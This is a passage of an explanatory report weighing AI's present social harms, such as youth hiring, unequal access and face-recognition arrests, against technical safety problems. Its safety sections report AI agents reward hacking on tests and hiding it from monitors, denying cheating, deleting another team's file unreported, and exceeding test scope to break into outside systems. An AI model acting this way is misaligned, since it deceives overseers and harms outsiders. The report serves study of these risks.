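
Canada is the main counterexample. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The agency could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions. It also found little sign that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found Canada's youth job market weakest among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly serve customers, stack shelves and cook, which a chatbot cannot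 do, so something else must be hurting them and may be hurting young graduates too.

A national average could still hide an effect on a small group. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in other occupations, while job losses and departures remained about equal between the two. This resembles the American pattern, although the Bank dates the change from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but reports that young people are losing ground to older people in fields related to AI.

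Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring into some entry-level office jobs, though nobody can yet measure the reduction well. They don't support claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is an unreliable way to measure its effect on jobs, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy new tools. Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively expected faster employment growth, which could mean that AI creates jobs or only that confident firms invest in it.

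### Who gets to use AI

More than two billion people can't use AI services because they are not online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had grown by almost a percentage point in six months. In the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, more than 60% of working-age people used generative AI.

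OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The gap in use can still widen, as it has here, when fast growth starts from a small base, and the two companies were also measuring different products. Neither figure distinguishes someone who asks a free chatbot one question a month from a programmer who runs a team of agents all day. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is at least about a fifth of average income in every country the World Bank classes as low-income. The gap in access to the strongest models is therefore probably wider than the gap in use, and developers widen it further if they withhold a model from the public as too dangerous.

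Use of generative AI also varies widely among and within rich countries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 33% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used it in 2025, with national figures ranging from 48% in Denmark to 18% in Romania. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults that year, 52% of those with a postgraduate degree had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with a high school education or less. Education is only a rough guide to income, but this gap suggests that people with higher incomes are more likely to have tried ChatGPT.

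Larger firms also use AI more. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI early in 2026, ranging from 64% of those with 20 to 49 employees to more than 80% of those with 500 or more. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since the most common reason firms gave for not using it more was that they lacked uses for it. Only 31% of the firms using it said they had already seen productivity gains. The Banque de France's euro-area survey suggests that differences between countries may grow, because firms in the countries where firms had invested more in AI also planned to invest more in future.

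Among people who have access, AI often helps the weakest workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. An assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices became faster and better, while the most skilled agents gained little speed and lost a little quality, probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar among 758 management consultants. But on a problem where GPT-4's output tended to be misleading, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

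AI can widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers when users must judge its advice for themselves. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones. It made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by 15 to 20%, while the others did almost 10% worse. The weaker businesses apparently did worse because their owners asked about harder problems, for which generic advice was less useful.

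These experiments measure differences between people who already have jobs or businesses. An assistant that makes a novice nearly as good as a veteran narrows the gap between them, but it may also let the employer manage with fewer novices. In customer service, for example, employment has fallen among young people but held up among older people, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The novices who remain do better than novices used to, but the comparison leaves out the people who were not hired.

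### What a better-aligned model would change

Progress on technical safety could speed up the displacement of workers, though that is a poor reason to want unreliable software. If engineers solved every problem on the 2016 list, a model would do exactly what its owner wanted and never cheat on a test, and an employer who wanted to replace ten junior accountants with it could do so. In the task model, greater reliability has two opposing effects on wages. It lets machines take on more tasks, which lowers labour's share, but it also saves more money on each task, which raises output. At present a firm that can't trust a model has to pay somebody to check its work, so cheating of the kind that METR found in o3 probably preserves a few jobs.

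Changing how a model is trained can reduce some of these harms. A model that reliably flagged its uncertain answers would be most useful to people who can't spot its mistakes, such as the consultants whom GPT-4 misled. Design also affects how much students learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. But the buyer usually decides whether a model is used to coach trainees or replace them, and training the model to follow the buyer's instructions does not protect the trainees.

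Tax policy affects the choice to automate more directly. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. A firm can then profit from automating a task even if the machine costs slightly more than the worker before tax. Equalising the rates would mostly discourage these marginal uses of so-so technologies, which harm wages for little gain. But a tax on capital also discourages investment that would have raised wages, and tax officials cannot easily tell which software will raise wages and which will harm them.

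Governments can instead let firms automate and then redistribute some of the gains. In the example above, capital owners' income rises by 10.6 and total wages fall by 0.6, so transferring about 6% of the owners' gain would fully compensate workers as a group. Enacting such a transfer would be politically difficult, especially if people whose labour is no longer needed gradually lose the influence they would use to demand a share.

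Competition policy affects who keeps the savings from AI in the first place. A company with the only good model can charge customers nearly as much as the model saves them, so its shareholders collect most of the gain. If several companies sell comparable models, prices fall and more of the gain reaches the public. Labour policy has to fit the way the harm arises. Redundancy pay doesn't help someone no firm has hired, so subsidies for apprenticeships or first jobs fit the payroll evidence better, although some of the money will go to firms that would have hired anyway. DG Trésor wants public help for firms adopting AI and for workers changing occupation. Unions can also bargain directly over how employers use AI. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use it.

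All of these remedies work best inside one country. If an American model replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippine government cannot tax most of the profit, and American voters have little reason to share it.

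## Technical safety problems and how they differ from social harms

No developer can yet build a model that reliably does what its owner wants. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) groups the reasons by where a project goes wrong. A designer may give a system the wrong objective, which leads to reward hacking and harmful side effects. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which creates the problem of scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI work that is too large, costly or difficult for people to check directly. Or the system may lack the right experience and so do damage while experimenting or fail when conditions change. More capable models could also deceive the people supervising them, or those people could lose control.

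### Reward hacking

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models for many tasks. Software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, so an attempt can score well without doing what the developer wants.

Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty programs. Each program comes with 20 tests, and an attempt counts as a success if the repaired version passes all of them. One program calculates late fees on invoices and fails the 6 tests that involve leap years. The model could correct the calendar arithmetic, or it could take a shortcut by leaving the arithmetic alone and adding six lines that each check for one test invoice and return the expected fee. Either change makes the program pass all 20 tests, but with the shortcut, leap-year invoices outside the tests still get the wrong fee.

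Training can make the shortcut more common. Say that honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and the shortcut passes 95% of the time, because copying an answer is easier than finding a bug. If the model takes the shortcut on a fraction p of its tasks, then

measured success = 0.40 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p

real success = 0.40 × (1 − p)

When 10% of attempts use the shortcut, measured success is 45.5% and real success is 36%. The shortcut scores better than the average attempt, so training makes it more frequent. By the time 90% of attempts use it, measured success has nearly doubled to 89.5%, which looks like excellent progress to a developer who checks only the score, but real success has fallen to 4%.

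A measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, a general pattern that economists call Goodhart's law. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot that cleans well normally uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach can earn its reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

The company could keep some tests secret, though GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes uncovered METR's hidden ones. It could also set problems that have no honest solution, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Telling a model not to cheat evidently reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such coding problems without that instruction and 20% with it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%.

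Amodei and colleagues also suggested "trip wires", loopholes that a designer plants and monitors. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies this idea to ordinary programming tasks, because the usual methods of detection, in which a person or another model reads through the work, are unreliable. Software can automatically detect the use of a planted loophole, but not of one that nobody planted.

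Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, includes the average rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. All three companies use reinforcement learning, so it does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. But a low average across these scenarios is weak evidence of how a model behaves on different tasks.

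### Oversight, side effects and unfamiliar conditions

Ideally, a developer would score each piece of work by how happy the user would be after studying it for several hours. Nobody has time to do this for millions of attempts, so developers train on signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user seems pleased at first glance. This makes reward hacking harder to catch, since a user who studied the work for hours might notice a shortcut that they would miss at a glance.

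Meta's HackBench measures how well models can check AI agents' work for cheating. It contains 169 records of agents carrying out research. In 41 of them the cheating occurred naturally, and in the other 128 Meta's researchers inserted it. Records average 264 commands, and the checking model has to find the cheating, which is typically a single command. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of cheating commands that a checker finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the checker would miss about a third of the cheating, and about a third of its accusations would be false. All but one of the other models scored below 53.

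Anthropic met the same difficulty when it investigated its own tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter selected 9.2 million for closer reading. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and the search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. How reassuring this result is depends on how well Claude can detect its own misconduct.

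A harmful side effect is damage to something that the objective leaves out. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase that stands in the way. In a Gray Swan test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a software agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

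A designer can forbid a robot from causing particular kinds of damage but can't list them all. Penalising the robot for any change to the room since it started would be more general, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. This avoids the first problem but creates another, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues compare side effects to externalities, which are costs, such as pollution, that fall on people outside a transaction. Many social harms of AI have the same structure.

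Unsafe exploration is damage that a system does while it learns by trial and error. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. When the dangers are few and known in advance, engineers can program the system to avoid them, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. For tasks with too many dangers to list, they let the system practise in a simulation.

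Testing an AI in a simulation protects outsiders only while the simulation stays isolated. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Actions that would have been harmless inside the simulation therefore affected other people's computers.

More generally, a system trained under one set of conditions may fail under another, often with great confidence. Suppose a diagnostic program errs on 2% of adults and 20% of children. At a hospital where 90% of patients are adults, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. At one where 90% are children, it is 18.2%, although the program has not changed. Engineers can predict this higher rate from the first hospital's data by weighting each patient by p*(x) / p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common patients of type x are in the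 training data and p*(x) is how common they are where the program will be used. In this example, each child has a weight of 9 and each adult a weight of 1/9.

This assumes that the same symptoms indicate the same diseases at both hospitals, which nobody can check without correct diagnoses from the second hospital. And if the training data contained no children, no weighting would help.

### Deceptive behaviour and loss of control

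A model behaves deceptively when it misleads people about what it has done or will do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that all five leading models it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). By contrast, o3 had answered honestly when METR asked whether its trick was what the user intended.

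Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read it, so supervisors don't have to rely on confessions. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found this far more effective for catching reward hacking than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. Even the weaker GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini. A developer might then lower a model's score whenever its reasoning reveals a cheat. In OpenAI's experiments, a little of this training improved the model, but too much taught it to keep cheating without writing about it.

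Google has since done something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

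If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). This was one small run, not part of any released model, and the reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end. But anyone judging the training by what the model wrote would have concluded that cheating was disappearing when it was increasing. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

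Learning to cheat might also lead a model to worse behaviour. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users, though nobody had trained it to do so, according to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. The researchers largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, presumably because it then did not learn to associate cheating with wrongdoing in general.

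AISI researchers repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their models reliably learned to cheat, but other misbehaviour appeared inconsistently and only in some tests. The link between cheating and general misconduct therefore exists in some conditions but is weaker than the first result suggested. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts to measure which training pressures make such traits more common, a question researchers have mostly debated qualitatively.

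Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. No model has escaped control permanently, but several have gone beyond what their operators allowed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error does not explain this case. In both this test and Anthropic's four incidents, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in released versions, so customers would be less likely to see the same behaviour.

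Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knew about was low. It listed ways it could be wrong, for example that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

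On this view, the main protection weakens as models improve. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. About two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk from July's models low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning for AI that automates AI research.

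### Six points of comparison

| | Social harms | Technical safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system do what its operator wants? | Often yes | No |
| Who suffers? | Mostly people with no say in how the system works | Often the operator or user first, then outsiders; in the worst case, everyone |
| What counts as evidence? | Records of use, surveys, payrolls, court cases | Experiments, transcripts, incidents, arguments about future systems |
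| How do people test a fix? | See whether life improves for those affected | Run the model again, on tests it may recognise |
| Who can apply a fix? | Legislatures, courts, buyers, unions, companies | Mainly the developer |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Money yes; lost privacy and lost years usually no | Usually so far; perhaps not after a loss of control |

Only the top row follows from the definitions. The others describe tendencies, and each has exceptions.

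Evidence about technical problems is better in one respect, because researchers can repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Google could compare training with and without the penalty, whereas economists can't rerun the years since 2022 without ChatGPT to see how many young people would have found jobs. But the worst technical failure has not happened, unlike the social harms in question, so researchers have to extrapolate to it from small failures in less capable models.

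Access to the evidence also differs. EFF obtained its records of police searches through public records requests, but AI companies have no similar obligation to give METR their records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

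Testing a fix is harder when the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI has found that its models increasingly reason about how they will be graded or monitored, in capability tests and games as well as alignment tests. A model that behaves well after such reasoning may behave differently when it sees no sign of a grader. Remedies for social harms can face the same problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In that case, though, the engineers knew what they had written, and investigators could eventually find out from them.

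Social harms and technical safety problems differ in who can fix them. A city can stop using licence-plate cameras without understanding how they work, but it cannot retrain GPT-6.2 Astra. A legislature can order a developer to make a model safe. If the developer does not know how, the order achieves little, except perhaps to keep the model off the market.

Most reported technical failures are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 accounts of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. A model that classified them rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody verified the accounts, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance, so these percentages can't be applied to AI use in general. The accounts do show that technical failures can already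 do permanent damage on a small scale. Many social harms, by contrast, are reversible in principle. For example, employers who stopped hiring trainees can start again, although the people they would have hired in the meantime will not get those years back.

### Uber, Tesla and the benevolent designer

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 categories against real accidents and concluded that they leave out much of what went wrong. Their first example is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software had not identified the woman, who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to take over in such cases, was looking at a phone.

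Uber's managers could review how operators behaved in the cars but "rarely did so", according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. The crash therefore also involved a failure of management, although it looks like a technical failure with an absent supervisor. Raji and Dobbe say the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. This slightly overstates the finding, because the board put the operator's inattention first and treated the company's failings as contributing causes.

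In the other crash, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was crossing its path. The system could not distinguish the white trailer from the sky, so it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have taken over at any moment. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's method of checking his attention by monitoring his use of the steering wheel did not work well enough. It also blamed the truck driver for failing to give way.

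The 2016 vocabulary fits these crashes better than Raji and Dobbe acknowledge. Both cars met conditions their software could not handle, and both companies relied on human oversight that failed predictably, since people tend to stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right. Tesla's weak check on its drivers was also an engineering problem. But no improvement in machine learning would have made Uber's managers look at the recordings, and even with a better pedestrian detector, the company would have faced the next unusual situation with the same habits.

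Raji and Dobbe's third case is Watson, an IBM system that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Health privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from official guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on evidence from 55 patients, of whom 4 had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Amodei and colleagues would call this a problem of learning from an easily obtained substitute for the real objective. Raji and Dobbe also conclude that some jobs do not suit machine learning, and that somebody should be willing to say so before spending the money.

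Raji and Dobbe's main criticism is that safety research assumes a benevolent designer. Under the 2016 definition of an accident, the whole task seems to be making a system do what its designer intends, but designers sometimes know that a product will harm people and build it anyway. Netflix published its users' film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations, and cancelled a second contest after users sued over their privacy. American law protects video rental records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest without the legal threat. They note that lesser legal risks, such as those from addictive design, have changed corporate behaviour much less. They also count harms from building a system at all, such as collecting millions of faces to train facial recognition, or paying people badly to label disturbing images.

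This is a fair criticism of the definition, but Amodei and colleagues did not claim that designers are benevolent, and they mentioned that a good system should avoid harming outsiders.

Better institutions would not be enough either, because they cannot oversee a system that nobody can inspect. A conscientious manager at Uber would have seen the phone on the recording, but one who read the model's reasoning at the end of Google's accidental experiment would have found no mention of more than a third of its hacks. METR, which had no product of its own to protect, reviewed Anthropic's models and still could not rule out misalignment. Some of its difficulties came from limits on what it could see or publish, and a law could change those limits. But Anthropic has full access to its own models and is also uncertain whether they are misaligned.

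### Harms that belong in both columns

The table sorts harms by what the operator wants, which can be hard to establish. For example, a video service's software may recommend whatever keeps people watching, and some teenagers then watch until three in the morning. If the company wants satisfied users and uses viewing time as a convenient measure, this is a case of reward hacking. If the company wants viewing time because it sells advertisements, the software works as intended and the harm is social. The code and the effect on teenagers may be the same in both cases. A company may also start with the first aim and adopt the second once it sees the revenue.

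The incidents with Claude and OpenAI's agents belong in both categories for a different reason. They were technical failures because the developers did not want their models to enter other organisations' systems. They were also social harms because those organisations had not agreed to take part in a test and had no say in how it was run. Better-behaved models would have prevented the harm, and a rule against giving models internet access during tests might have too.

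A model that leaks personal data is perhaps the clearest case. When ChatGPT repeated private passages from its training data, it did something OpenAI had tried to prevent, and the people whose details appeared may never have used it. Engineers can limit such leaks with differential privacy. But OpenAI had also decided to train on text containing people's private details without asking them, and a regulator could have objected to that even if the model had never repeated any of it. Neither retraining the model nor fining the company can make a leaked address private again once somebody has copied it.

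## The case for putting present social harms first

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC this was "not unreasonable". Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined calls for a slowdown (Bond, Neely and Nadworny 2026, *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown*).

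Many people who study the harm AI already does were suspicious. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and then founded an independent research institute, has argued this for years. So have the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who present a podcast about exaggerated claims for AI. They and others, including the editors of *Nature* in 2023, give five main reasons for putting social harms first:

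- The victims exist and can be named.
- The evidence is direct.
- Talk of AI as an actor hides the people responsible for it.
- Warnings of doom serve the companies that issue them.
- People who are already disadvantaged should not have to wait.

Gebru, Bender and Hanna also think AI is much less capable than its makers say. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses executives of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. If she is right, there is little reason to fear losing control of these systems. But most of the five reasons don't depend on this claim, because a capable system can seriously harm people as easily as a faulty one can.

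### Known victims and direct evidence

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches he had not stolen. Software had matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photo. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone. Because the harm had already happened, Williams could describe it, lawyers could examine the records, and the police could change their procedure, none of which is possible for harms from a machine that nobody has built.

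Gebru's best-known research measured a similar fault. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test, all three companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by more than 17 percentage points. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru makes the related complaint that language models learn from the internet, which "represents hegemonic views".

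In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that documented harms like these should come before the risk of extinction, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which would also be catastrophic but which societies spend little on preventing because it is so unlikely. They wanted some research on extinction to continue, but objected to making the risk a global priority.

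Some critics thought extinction very unlikely because AI depends on people. A hostile AI would need them until machines ran the mines, chip factories and power stations, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. Torben Swoboda and colleagues examine this as one of three common arguments against existential risk in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The argument relies heavily on doubts about what AI can do, and it looks much weaker now. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while still depending on people for electricity. AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would exterminate them soon, but a weak reason to think they will always be able to control it. People also have to notice a chance to intervene before they can use it, and Anthropic's first search for its own incidents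 missed one of the four. These incidents don't show that extinction is likely, but it is no longer reasonable to call loss of control pure speculation.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the critics misunderstand how to handle risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to *Nature*, Price (2024) applies a rule that pilots and surgeons already follow, which is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, which Price suggests as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. With eight billion people alive, even a risk of one in ten million amounts to 800 expected deaths, and Hubinger's 10% amounts to 800 million.

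Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the concern aside bears a much heavier burden of proof than anyone who wants to investigate it. He is persuasive about investigating, but his rule is less useful for dividing a budget, which also depends on how much good the money would do. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% and a research grant would remove a millionth of it. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 8 billion × 0.000001 = 80 lives, so a programme certain to save 100 would do more good. If the grant would remove a hundred-thousandth of the risk, the expected benefit is 800 lives and the grant would do more. Nobody knows such figures to within a factor of ten, so someone could accept Price's rule and still decide to fund work on the harms of face recognition.

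Price also advises listening to experts, but Bender questions who counts as one. Ball quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The people who build a model know how it behaves in tests, but nobody has lived alongside machines more capable than people. Hubinger's 10% and the sceptics' much lower figure are both judgements.

Harm is easier to prove and compensate when the victim can be identified, but that doesn't make it worse. A city can't identify the people its bridge inspections have saved. Remedies for social harms also mostly benefit people nobody can identify yet. Detroit's new rule, for example, came too late for Williams and protects people the police have not yet arrested.

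### Who answers for a machine

An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that they could claim a discount after flying. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

Gebru thinks AI companies want a similar escape on a larger scale. She says they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", which implies that the machine cannot want anything. Ordinary descriptions of incidents do leave people out. "Claude entered another organisation's systems" is true, but it omits whoever connected the test to the internet by mistake or decided to run the model without its usual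 safeguards.

Engineers still need to describe what a model does. It would be hard to explain o3's cheating without saying that o3 searched the grader for the answer. Describing a machine as an actor doesn't have to excuse its owner. A tiger acts on its own, but in many countries its keeper is legally liable for any injury it causes, even if the keeper took every reasonable care. A company evades responsibility when it uses the machine's behaviour as a reason not to examine its own.

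This argument holds whether AI is weak or powerful, and it gets stronger as models improve, because more dangerous models need better safeguards. It even favours research on technical safety, because a company that has to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to prevent it, although no court could award damages after an extinction.

Accountability also applies to the research itself. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, Gebru calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She says researchers neglect basic practices such as documenting their systems and keeping test questions out of the training data, and she wants research to be funded by sources other than companies and the military. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise argues that companies steer the whole field because they own the computing power that large models need. If so, outsiders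 should be wary of companies' claims about their products' dangers as well as their abilities.

### Whom the warnings serve

*Nature* argued in 2023 that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Gebru made the argument more fully to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI when climate change was the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. Gebru thinks such warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic made their warnings more dramatic because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts.

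Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) describes two groups, the "boosters" who promise wonders and the "doomers" who predict disaster, according to a KQED episode on AI hype. The book argues that both groups advertise the technology's power. Lennard adds that executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, and that the people who profit from AI may also profit from investment in AI safety.

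On 29 September, Musk, Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other executives signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Weeks of warnings about human extinction had led to promises that no court could enforce, which gave the critics more evidence. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Binding rules can also favour large companies. A safety test that costs $10 million is trivial for a company with annual sales of $50 billion but ruinous for a rival with sales of $5 million.

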